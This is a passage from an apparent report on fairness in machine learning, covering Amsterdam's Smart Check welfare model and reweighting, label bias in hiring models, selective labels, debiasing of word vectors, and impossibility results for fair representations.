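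Amsterdam adjusted its weights in these same four directions, but grouped people by Western and non-Western nationality. Its handbook credits the method to Kamiran and Calders. The city probably used the standard formula, but Lighthouse Reports describes only the directions of the weights, not their sizes.

Kamiran and Calders, however, wanted statistical parity, while Amsterdam wanted equal shares of wrongly flagged people, which the formula does not guarantee. The city could find out whether the weights produced that result only by testing the model.

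Kamiran and Calders found that their methods reduced the gap between groups with a small loss of accuracy. Reweighting performed respectably, but less well than changing the labels of borderline cases. They trained each model on nine-tenths of a dataset and tested it on the remaining tenth, so the people in the test came from the same population as those in the training data. Amsterdam, however, needed its correction to work on future applicants.

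### Before the pilot

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then rechecked the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

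Reweighting seemed to solve the city's problem. The reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of people with Western and non-Western nationalities. In internal tests, it was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the City of Amsterdam's entry for the model in a public register of algorithms, states that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

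Other gaps grew, including the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ, but that slightly overstates it, because the trade-off depends on which measures are held fixed.

Reweighting by nationality also widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people. The first model's rate was already higher for parents. The gap probably widened because the model had no column for nationality, so it could respond to the new weights only by changing how it used other features, such as assets or previous addresses. This affected everyone who shared those features. A city spokesperson later said that its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

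Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had sent officials a similar warning that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants as a whole while the model still discriminated against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. The standard formula handles one trait at a time, usually with two values. A city could calculate weights for every combination of traits, but with 3,400 cases many combinations would contain only a few people. As a partial improvement, Liang, Hsieh and Lee suggest weights that also take account of non-sensitive features.

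### The live pilot

The city then tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. (The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the register.) This time a flag could lead to an investigation.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than non-Dutch nationals. The city had found the same pattern among its caseworkers when it measured their bias for comparison.

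| More often wrongly flagged | Caseworkers | First model, in testing | Reweighted model, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
| By sex | Women | Men | Women |

Smart Check also failed as a screening tool. It was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, and the applications it flagged were about as likely to deserve scrutiny as those flagged by caseworkers. It is unclear how directly the model was compared with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports says that the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two.

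Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### What went wrong

The extra investigations are easier to explain than the new bias. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", because the data included only people the city had already chosen to investigate. In the ordinary process, caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the people they dealt with. A model trained on people already chosen for investigation will give scores that are much too high for the people caseworkers ordinarily see.

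For a rough sense of how large the effect can be, suppose that exactly half of the training cases deserved investigation and that 7 percent of live applications do. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 7/93 adjusts them for the live applications and gives about 0.096 to 1. The threshold meant to indicate "more likely than not" would then flag people with a 9 percent chance of deserving investigation. This assumes that the features are as informative as before and that the caseworkers' 7 percent is close to the true figure.

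Lighthouse Reports likewise concludes that the threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it. This is the best-supported explanation of why the model flagged too many people, but it doesn't explain why the people it wrongly flagged were now more often Dutch and female.

A change in who applied may explain why the pilot's results differed from the first test's. The city's handbook warns that the people a model assesses in use may differ from those in the development sample, and gives the pandemic as an example of an event that made older data less useful. The first test used applications from a pandemic year, but the pilot did not. This explanation is plausible, but it remains a guess without a comparison of the two sets of applicants. The well-established difference between past investigations and ordinary applications can't be the whole explanation, because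 the first test also used recent applications and the reweighted model appeared fair by nationality there.

The weights were based on the earlier data, so they might have overcorrected if the bias against non-Dutch applicants was smaller in 2023. However, the gap between men and women also reversed, even though the city had not reweighted by sex. Either the correction for nationality had a side effect on women, as it apparently did on parents, or something else had changed.

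Subjective labels are another possible explanation. Whether a flag was "wrong" depended on an investigator's opinion, both in the training data and in the tests. If investigators were quicker to clear Dutch applicants or women, the figures would show more wrong flags for those groups whatever the model did. That could help explain why the caseworkers and the reweighted model showed the same pattern. But the first model showed the opposite pattern when investigators checked it, so their habits could explain the reversal only if they had changed between the tests.

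Finally, chance may have played a part, since 1,600 applications is a small sample. Suppose that half came from men and half from women, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women. This is a 22 percent difference, but a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the true rates were equal. If the model instead wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, the difference would still be 22 percent, but chance would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in 200. The percentage alone is therefore little help in judging how seriously to take the reversal.

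The figures have weaknesses too. European data protection law kept the city from sharing individual records, so it ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned totals. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its new results for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain, although the overall findings were the same.

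The project's training data is known to have been unrepresentative and its labels subjective, and the low threshold is a probable cause of the excess flags. Nobody has established why the bias changed direction.

### Whether to build it at all

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected long before these results. City staff first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021, and its comments led them to use fewer variables and drop age. *Slimme Check* (2024), a notice from the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, credits the council with "valuable input". But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it.

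The council's main practical argument was that only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, which made an algorithm disproportionate. This argument has some force, because at that rate a system that catches 80 percent of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others would flag 24 correctly and 97 wrongly out of every 1,000 applications. Smart Check looked for all serious errors, not only fraud, so its base rate would have been higher. Even so, better weights for the training data would not have resolved the council's doubt that the search was worth the intrusion.

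De Zwart went further and questioned whether a city may use past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. He asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such an algorithm would use the same kind of data, but a wrong flag would do much less harm.

Dropping the model brought back a process that the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. For this reason, Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, calls the decision to stop "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old process discriminated and says the council had always said so.

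Berkers is right that stopping the pilot did nothing for the people whom caseworkers wrongly flag. His argument would be stronger if Smart Check had been fairer or more accurate than they were, but in the pilot it had a similar bias and led to more investigations. Smart Check's clearest benefit was that it prompted the city to measure its caseworkers' bias at all. City of Amsterdam (2020), a letter to the city council, shows that councillors had already asked how staff prevented bias in handling welfare applications. The city has since promised a full report on human bias in this work but has postponed it several times.

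## Hiring records: when the labels are biased too

Amsterdam did not know how many of its investigators' judgements were wrong, so it could not tell how far to trust its fairness figures. Employers have the same problem. A model that screens job applicants usually learns from past decisions about whom to call back. If the recruiters were prejudiced, those recorded decisions are systematically wrong in favour of one group, which is called label bias.

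Ordinary hiring records don't show how large the bias is. Suppose a firm called back 19 percent of its younger applicants and 14 percent of its older ones. The recruiters may have discriminated, or the younger applicants may have been better qualified, and the records don't measure true ability. Records also leave out people who never reached the firm. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found no candidates aged 55 or over in the hiring pipeline, although this age group makes up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force. An auditor comparing error rates among the recorded candidates would therefore have had no data on this age group.

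### Forty thousand invented applicants

Audit studies avoid the problem of unknown ability by using invented applicants. Researchers write matched applications, randomly vary the trait being studied, send the applications to real employers and count the replies. The groups are alike on average in everything else, so employers who ignored the trait would reply to both groups equally often.

Neumark, Burn and Button (2019), in *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*, did this for age. They sent over 40,000 résumés to 13,371 sales, administrative, cleaning and security openings in 11 American cities. The invented applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old. The middle group got 18 percent fewer callbacks than the youngest, and the oldest got 35 percent fewer. Making such applicants comparable takes care, because a 65-year-old with no more experience than a 30-year-old may look odd to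 an employer. They designed their study partly to address this weakness in earlier experiments.

Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, used the employers' replies to train hiring models. After they merged the two older groups, the callback rate was 19 percent for younger applicants and 14 percent for older ones. This gap measures discrimination, although the same gap in ordinary hiring records would be ambiguous. Unbiased labels would therefore have equal callback rates for both groups.

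Defenders of data repair often have to assume this equality. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) states the assumption explicitly and acknowledges that it may be unrealistic in some settings. It gives arrests for certain crimes as an example where the assumption is reasonable, since the groups offend at similar rates even though their arrest rates differ sharply.

### How equal error rates can hide bias

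In a hypothetical pool of 100 younger and 100 older applicants, 40 in each group deserve a callback. The recruiters call all 40 deserving younger applicants and 10 undeserving ones, but only 30 of the deserving older applicants. A model trained on these decisions picks 80 percent of the people the recruiters called and 20 percent of the rest, whatever their age or ability.

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
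| People the model picks | 50 | 38 |
| False positive rate, using the recruiters' labels | 20% (10 of 50) | 20% (14 of 70) |
| False negative rate, using the recruiters' labels | 20% (10 of 50) | 20% (6 of 30) |
| False positive rate, using true merit | 30% (18 of 60) | 20% (12 of 60) |
| False negative rate, using true merit | 20% (8 of 40) | 35% (14 of 40) |

The model misses 35 percent of the deserving older applicants and 20 percent of the deserving younger ones, but an auditor who has only the recruiters' labels will report equal error rates. The model picked 8 of the 10 undeserving younger people whom the recruiters had called, and the auditor will count these as successes. It also passed over 8 of the 10 deserving older people whom the recruiters had turned down, and the auditor will count these as correct rejections.

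Statistical parity would expose the problem, because it compares 50 picks with 38 and uses no labels. But it is the right test here only because the two groups are equally able, which an auditor of real applicants would not know.

### Testing the repair

Sariola and colleagues tested a common repair. They randomly deleted training records of older applicants who got no callback, stopping when both age groups had the same callback rate. In the full dataset, this would mean deleting about 6,300 of 21,945 people. Like reweighting, this repair changes how much each kind of example counts but leaves every remaining label unchanged.

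The researchers trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose answers are averaged) and a small neural network. Each model selected the 16 percent of test applicants it scored highest, which matched the employers' overall callback rate. The researchers then subtracted the false positive rate for older applicants from the rate for younger ones. A positive gap means that, among applicants who should not have had a callback, the model selected younger people at a higher rate than older people.

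To see how label bias affected this measure, they also corrected the labels. They used a random forest to estimate each applicant's chance of a callback at their actual age and at the other age, and treated the difference as an estimate of how much age had mattered for that person. They then took a callback away from a younger applicant who seemed to have received it because of their youth, gave one to a rejected older applicant, and repeated this until the two groups' callback rates were equal.

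| Random forest's training data | Test labels | False positive gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | As recorded | +3.8 |
| Resampled | As recorded | −3.1 |
| Resampled | Corrected | +4.2 |
| Corrected | Corrected | +1.7 |

On the recorded labels, resampling seemed to have removed the bias against older applicants and even slightly overcorrected for it, but the bias remained on the corrected labels. The neural network's gap on corrected labels was 9.5 points, the source of the paper's headline figure of about 10 percent. The usual test, which uses the recorded labels, was most misleading where employers had discriminated most. When the researchers doubled the discrimination in the data, the resampled forest had a gap of −3.8 points on the recorded labels and +13.3 on the corrected ones.

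Resampling changes how many rejected older people the model trains on, but it can't identify which of them were wrongly rejected. A qualified older applicant who was wrongly rejected and stays in the data is still labeled as someone to turn down.

Real applicants also differ in their qualifications, so the researchers made a version of the data in which 90 percent of younger applicants and 10 percent of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that employers liked. The resampled neural network appeared to disadvantage younger applicants by 11 points on the recorded labels, but it disadvantaged older applicants by 27 points on the corrected labels. Some of those 27 points may be an artefact, because the correction is meant to equalize callback rates even though younger applicants in this version were more likely to speak Spanish.

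There are also reasons to doubt the exact size of the main result. In the full data, about 400 swaps are enough to equalise the callback rates. If the forest's picks stayed the same, relabelling so few people could move its gap by about five points at most. The reported gap moved by 7.3 points, so the two evaluations probably differed in some other way. It is also hard to know whose labels to change, because the forest ranks an applicant who got a callback above one who didn't only 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. As printed, the procedure chooses the older applicants for whom age seems to have mattered *least*, which looks like a mistake. Finally, the model trained on corrected labels was tested on labels corrected by the same method, which makes its results look better than they are.

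Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the applicants' true quality and that the correction may introduce new biases. I trust the direction of their result more than its size, because the invented example produces the same kind of error without any estimation.

### When prejudice makes the model favour its victims

In the age study, the label was the employers' biased decision itself. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that the effect can reverse when the label is a result observed after the decision. Such results, like a bank's repayment records, exist only for people who were selected. Computer scientists call them selective labels.

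Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job with equally good résumés. Half of each group impress the manager at interview, and 80 percent of these would do the job well, compared with 40 percent of the other half. Each group therefore contains 60 good workers. The manager is prejudiced against group B, so she hires everyone from group A but only the half of group B that impressed her. She keeps no record of the interviews.

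| What the model learns to predict | Group A | Group B | Group it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the manager hired the person | 100% | 50% | A |
| Whether the person did well, using hires only | 60% | 80% | B |
| Whether the person did well, counting everyone rejected as a failure | 60% | 40% | A |

A model that predicts the manager's decision reproduces her prejudice. A model that predicts performance among the people she hired favours group B, because she held that group to a higher standard and the members who met it are better than average. The effect grows as she raises the standard. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. The reversal disappears if the firm fills in the missing results with zeros, as in the last row, a practice they report is common in certain medical applications.

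Rambachan and Roth checked the theory on New York police records of street stops from 2008 to 2013. In these records, prejudice produces more data about the disadvantaged group instead of less, because a biased officer searches Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion. Those searches therefore find contraband less often. Rambachan and Roth hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the algorithm, to stand in for things officers notice but don't record. They then simulated different degrees of bias by treating some searches as if they had never happened. As the bias grew, a model trained on what the searches found placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half of the population, while models trained to predict the search itself, or to treat unsearched people as carrying nothing, placed more of them there.

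The reversal happens only if the decision-maker uses information missing from the data and the model has access to people's group or can infer it from proxies. If the model can only partly infer the group, it may favour either one. The later result must also be measured fairly. Employers are most likely to break this last condition, because their measure of job performance is often a supervisor's opinion. If supervisors deny credit to a quarter of the good workers hired from group B, the group's recorded success rate falls from 80 to 60 percent and its advantage disappears. If they deny it to half, the rate falls to 40 percent and the model favours group A again.

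Rambachan and Roth don't claim that a model with reversed bias is fair. In the example it overrates group B, whose members are no better than those of group A. They also point out that if a manager lowers the bar for a group as affirmative action, the people she hires from it will do less well on average, and a model trained on their performance may rate the whole group lower.

Their argument refutes "bias in, bias out" as a general law, but it doesn't contradict the age study. Callbacks are employers' decisions, so both papers imply that a model trained on them will inherit the employers' prejudice. An audit study could not provide labels based on job performance, because its invented applicants never start work.

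### Measuring without trustworthy labels

Data repair and outcome measurement can therefore both fail when the recorded decisions are biased. A team that resamples those decisions still trains its model on the same wrong answers, and an auditor who counts errors against those answers may approve the model. Using job performance as the label instead helps only with the people the firm hired. The manager in the example rejected 20 people from group B who would have done well, a third of the group's good workers. The firm has no record of this, so it cannot calculate her false negative rate from its files.

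*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows mathematically that naive ways of handling missing labels do not guarantee fairness. Its method predicts those labels with a second model and uses that model's confidence to determine when the true fairness measure is still satisfied. In partly simulated settings, the method performed about as well as a system with access to every label.

Sariola and colleagues want researchers to collect better evidence through audits, and to use it both to test hiring models and to decide how many labels to correct before training. Audits are expensive, and their own evidence covers one trait and four kinds of entry-level job.

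An auditor can also run the experiment on the model itself, without labels, by giving it two versions of an application that differ only in signs of sex and comparing the scores. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, used this method on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, as the truth, then raised men's scores and lowered women's by the same number of points. A model trained on numerical summaries of the application texts reproduced about 91 percent of the gap they had added. When they shifted scores by 2.5 points in each direction, almost no women remained in the top fifth.

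The model had no column for sex, but it could infer sex almost perfectly from the texts. Even after the researchers removed names, pronouns and similar clues, a model could tell a man's file from a woman's 81 percent of the time. They got better results by training a model only on scores for 396 criteria, such as coursework and work experience, which they drew up with admissions staff. A language model scored each application on these criteria. The new model showed almost no bias in the paired test and admitted the strongest and most gender-balanced classes of all the methods compared. But the comparison favours this approach, because the criteria came from the same programme whose scores were treated as the truth.

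The paired test cannot show where a bias came from. A model trained on the unaltered scores marked men down slightly, although Isley and colleagues found no significant bias in those scores. They attribute this to the text summaries, which left out relevant information that was correlated with sex, so the model used sex as a stand-in. They suggest the same may have happened with Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which penalised résumés containing the word "women's". Most people cite that tool as a case of biased historical decisions. When Isley and colleagues forced their model to score the male and female versions of each application alike, it admitted fewer women and a weaker class.

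A list of legitimate criteria does not remove every kind of label bias either. In another simulation, the researchers biased the scores in favour of applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The model still passed the paired test, because changing an applicant's apparent sex does not change their degree. But the quality of the class fell as the bias grew, because the model learned to give too much weight to subject of study, which was one of the criteria.

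## Word vectors: removing gender from the data

The admissions model in Isley and colleagues' study picked up applicants' sex from numerical summaries of their texts. An obvious fix is to remove information about sex from the summaries before training a model on them. The best-known attempt used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied a popular set of vectors that an algorithm called word2vec had learned from Google News articles. The set represents each of 3 million words and phrases with 300 numbers. The algorithm learns only from which words occur near one another, and it gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts.

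Differences between vectors carry meaning too. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so a program can solve "man is to king as woman is to what?" by arithmetic. The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Bolukbasi and colleagues had a program generate 150 word pairs that were supposed to differ as "she" differs from "he", and ten American crowd workers rated each pair. At least half of the workers saw a gender stereotype in 29 of the pairs (19 percent), including "nurse" and "surgeon".

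These associations could affect people through products that use the vectors. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a search engine ranks two computer science students' web pages, which are identical except for the names Mary and John. Computing terms lie closer to male names, so John's page comes first.

### Subtracting a direction

The repair starts with ten word pairs that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father". Subtracting one word of each pair from the other gives ten differences, most of which point roughly the same way. Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated the single direction that best accounts for all ten and called it the gender direction, g. To find how far a word w lies along it, one multiplies the matching numbers of w and g and adds up the results, which mathematicians write as w · g. The repaired vector is

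w − (w · g) g,

stretched back to its original length of 1.

With two numbers per word instead of 300, let "she" be (0.8, 0.6), "he" (−0.8, 0.6) and "nurse" (0.6, 0.8). The difference between "she" and "he" is (1.6, 0), so the gender direction is (1, 0). "Nurse" lies 0.6 along it. Subtracting 0.6 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.8), and stretching this to length 1 gives (0, 1). The same multiply-and-add rule measures how similar two words are:

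| | Similarity to "she" | Similarity to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| "Nurse" before the repair | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| "Nurse" after the repair | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Words that have a gender by definition, such as "queen", keep it. The researchers used dictionary definitions to pick out 218 of these words, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449. They treated every other word as neutral. A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that "babysit" is equally close to both. A small drawback is that this also removes the information that "grandfather", unlike "grandmother", can be a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation".

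After the repair, crowd workers found stereotypes in 6 percent of the generated pairs, down from 19 percent. The original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the repaired ones completed it with "physician". Scores on standard tests of word meaning hardly changed. Bolukbasi and colleagues conceded that the original associations might be useful statistics in some applications, but they recommended the repaired vectors as safer.

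### What the subtraction left behind

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested these vectors and a second set, which Zhao and colleagues had trained from scratch in 2018. Their training method pushes gender information into the last number of each vector, so that users can drop that number. The two teams that made the vectors had measured bias by a word's position along the gender direction.

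Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that leaned most female in the original vectors and the 500 that leaned most male. They used an algorithm to sort the repaired vectors for these words into two clusters by similarity, without any information about gender. In another test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and used it to predict the original leaning of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be right half the time.

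| | Clusters matching gender, before | After | Classifier accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Retrained vectors | 100% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

The gender information survived because the repair changes each word's distance from "he" and "she" but barely changes the distances between the other words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

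Adding a third number to the small example shows this. Suppose the number reflects how often a word appears in passages about looking after people, and "she" and "he" have the same value for it, so the gender direction does not capture it.

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Nurse" | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| "Hairdresser" | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
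| "Captain" | (−0.6, 0.64, −0.48) | (0, 0.8, −0.6) |

The similarity between "nurse" and "hairdresser" fell from 0.97 to 0.96. The similarity between "nurse" and "captain" rose from −0.18 to 0.28, but the two words are still far apart. Anyone can recover the old gender leaning of each of the three words from the sign of the third number in its vector.

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew about this problem, which they called indirect bias. They noticed that "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and calculated that gender accounted for 67 percent of its similarity to "softball". After the repair, "receptionist" moved down the list of words associated with "softball" and "infielder" moved up. But their calculation counts only what the gender direction contributes, so once that direction is removed, the result is zero for any two neutral words, however much gender information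 remains in the rest of the vectors.

Gonen and Goldberg's test is also weaker evidence against debiasing than its percentages make it seem. It used the most strongly gendered words in the vocabulary, including "breastfeeding" and "bra" at one end and "rookie" and "training camp" at the other. An algorithm could separate many of these words by topic, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had wanted to keep topics intact. For example, "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but they are also similar because both relate to mathematics.

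Still, a model can rely on a topic as easily as on a stereotype. Gonen and Goldberg worry that a résumé classifier could learn from biased hiring records to prefer words typical of men's résumés. It could do so without the words "he" and "she", so debiasing the word vectors would do little to stop it. They did not measure how much a real classifier would discriminate.

### Removing everything a linear model can use

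Ten word pairs give only a rough estimate of how the 300 numbers in a word vector encode gender. *LEACE* (2023) describes a more thorough method, which uses examples labelled with a trait, such as gender, to learn what to remove. The paper proves that no linear model can then predict the trait better than one that gives the same answer for every example.

A linear model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so a group's average score is the weighted sum of its average numbers. If women and men have the same average on every number, they get the same average score whatever the weights are. *LEACE* also proves the converse, that linear models fail completely to predict a trait *only* if the groups' averages are equal. The method rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the part that is correlated with the trait, and undoes the rescaling. Of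 all the linear edits that make the averages equal, this one changes the data least. Given labelled words, the method would have caught the third number in the example above. Researchers can apply the same operation inside a language model, layer by layer, and they have since tried related edits on models that screen job applicants.

Groups with equal average scores can still get different outcomes and be told apart. If everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0 and half scores 1, both averages are 0.5. But a threshold of 0.6 accepts nobody from the first group and half of the second, and a nonlinear model could identify everyone's group by checking whether the score is 0.5. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that equal averages are guaranteed exactly only for the data used to fit the method, not for new cases.

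They also found a subtler failure in medical data. A hospital might share numerical summaries of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but want to conceal which patients had a chest tube. In the X-rays they studied, tubes and collapsed lungs often appeared together. After erasure with LEACE, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

He and colleagues show why this happened. They prove that when a trait and a diagnosis are associated, any edit that removes the linear information about the trait both overall and within each diagnosis must also remove the linear information about the diagnosis. Their version of the method removes only the differences within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the accuracy that the original had lost, but it deliberately leaves in whatever can be inferred about the tube from the diagnosis. The hospital must also know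 in advance which diagnosis its partners want to predict.

### Clean features for anyone to use

In 2013 Zemel and colleagues proposed that a regulator or other trusted curator turn records about people into new features from which nobody could tell their group. Anyone could then train any model on these features, and the model would be fair without further effort. If such features, which researchers call fair representations, worked as hoped, they would be debiased for every use, and the curator would not need to know in advance what the data were for.

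Features that carry no information about group membership do ensure statistical parity, since any rule based on them selects both groups at the same rate. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, worked out what this costs when the base rates differ. For any yes-or-no prediction that satisfies statistical parity,

error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ difference between their base rates.

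In the bank example from the start of this report, the base rates of default were 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. Suppose the bank now flags 35 of every 100 borrowers in each group. Even a perfect choice of whom to flag misses 15 defaulters in group A and wrongly flags 15 borrowers in group B. In each group, the minimum number of errors is the difference between the number flagged and the number who default. Whatever number the bank flags in both groups, these two differences add up to at least 30, so at least one group must have an error rate of 15 percent or more.

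The bound applies to every algorithm that satisfies statistical parity, including one trained on raw data, so it results from requiring parity and not from cleaning the features in particular. It is also too loose to show on its own that parity would make this bank less accurate, because the bank's original system already made 20 errors per 100 people in each group, or 40 in total.

The proof assumes that the recorded labels are correct, which matters a great deal in hiring. In the age experiment, employers' callback rates for equally good groups of applicants differed by five percentage points. If a model selected both groups at the same rate and was judged against those decisions, its error rates for the two groups would add up to at least five percentage points, but many of those "errors" would be corrections of the employers' decisions.

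A borrower may care less about parity than about equal error rates. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, whose main result is that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair, also prove that features cannot guarantee both if base rates differ, unless they are useless for prediction. The argument takes a few lines. Let some value of a feature occur in a share x of the people who default and a share y of those who repay. For error rates to be equal under any rule, x and y must be the same in both groups. The value then occurs in

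0.5x + 0.5y of group A and 0.2x + 0.8y of group B.

Parity requires these to be equal, so 0.3(x − y) = 0 and x = y. The value is then equally common among people who default and people who repay, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

Relaxing the criteria a little makes some prediction possible. Take as a measure of usefulness the share of defaulters whom the bank flags minus the share of good customers whom it flags. Matsui Smola and Smola show that

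usefulness ≤ (gap in flagging rates + gap in error rates) ÷ gap in base rates.

Here the gap in error rates is the larger of the gaps in the false positive and false negative rates. The bank's original system had a usefulness of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in both groups, with an 18-point gap in flagging rates and no gap in error rates. Since 0.18/0.30 = 0.6, the bank was already at the limit. It could halve the gap in flagging rates and keep its error rates equal only by losing half its usefulness, for instance by choosing half of all borrowers at random and not flagging them, whatever their scores.

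Existing methods often do worse than the limit requires. When the same researchers trained several kinds of fair features on two income datasets and on records from the COMPAS risk score, most of the results fell well below the limit.

### Unknown populations and unknown tasks

These bounds concern a single prediction task. A curator who publishes features for general use does not know who will use them, on whom, or for what. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) examine this situation in *Impossibility results for fair representations*. Under their standard, *every* rule that someone could build on the features must be fair, even if that person wants to discriminate.

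No useful features can offer this protection for every population. Any rule that accepts some people and rejects others must accept some people in one group and reject some in the other. In a population of only these people, the rule accepts everyone from one group and nobody from the other, which is the worst possible violation of statistical parity. Such a population is contrived, but milder versions are common. A curator may balance the features on loan applicants nationwide, but a branch near a university may attract mostly students from one group and mostly established professionals from the other.

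Even with a fixed population, the problem remains if there are two tasks, such as predicting who will repay a loan and who will do well in a job. Lechner and colleagues prove that if the groups' base rates differ on either task, no set of features can both allow perfect predictions for the two tasks and guarantee equal error rates for both.

If the features identify exactly who will repay and who will work well, a lender could perversely decide to lend to the good workers, and an employer could hire the people who repay. The guarantee has to cover these rules too. For the lender's rule to have equal error rates, the share of good workers among people who repay must be the same in both groups, and so must the share among people who don't. For the employer's rule, the share who repay must be the same among good workers, and the same among the rest. Together these conditions fix the relative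 sizes of all four combinations of good or bad worker and good or bad borrower. The two groups must then have the same mix of the four, and therefore the same base rates, which contradicts the assumption. (The published proof passes over one harmless exception. If the tasks are exact opposites, such as predicting repayment and predicting default, the same features can serve both.)

A curator can't solve this by checking features one at a time, either. For example, half of each group might answer yes to each of two yes-or-no questions, so neither answer alone helps identify a person's group. But if members of group A always give the same answer to both questions and members of group B always give different ones, the two answers together identify everyone's group. Lechner and colleagues also show that removing the same feature can make the most accurate model fairer or less fair, depending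 on which other features the model uses.

The theorems' conclusions depend on how strict their requirements are. Few real features allow perfect prediction, and many users want to be fair. Extra features never hurt a user looking for a fair and accurate rule, because they only add options, but they also never reduce the opportunity for a user who wants to discriminate. How much a curator should release therefore depends on who will receive the data.

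### Cleaning for a known purpose

Data can still be cleaned for a known purpose. Lechner and colleagues acknowledge that a curator who knows the population can build features that ensure statistical parity. Equalizing error rates also requires labels for the particular task. *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks* (2023) stresses that Lechner and colleagues' result on parity rules out features that are fair for every task, but not features that are fair for a single task. A lender could clean its own applicants' records for one kind of loan and one criterion, then recheck the result whenever its applicants change. Amsterdam's reweighting was a repair of this kind, and it may have failed in the pilot because the applicants had changed.

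*Fair Representation* (2021) makes a stronger case for fair representations, arguing that a single set of features can guarantee approximate fairness on several criteria at once, even for tasks the curator does not know. It accepts that exact fairness on all of them is possible only when base rates are equal. The approximate guarantee could be valuable to a hospital or a statistics office that shares data about a stable population. But no guarantee can hold under every change of population, because in Lechner and colleagues' first argument the gap reaches 100 percentage points, which no reasonable approximation would allow.

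### Traits that pass through filtered text

Any kind of data cleaning depends on the curator knowing what to look for, which is a lot to assume with the text that trains language models. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that nobody can yet work out which changes to training data would give a model a chosen level of bias.

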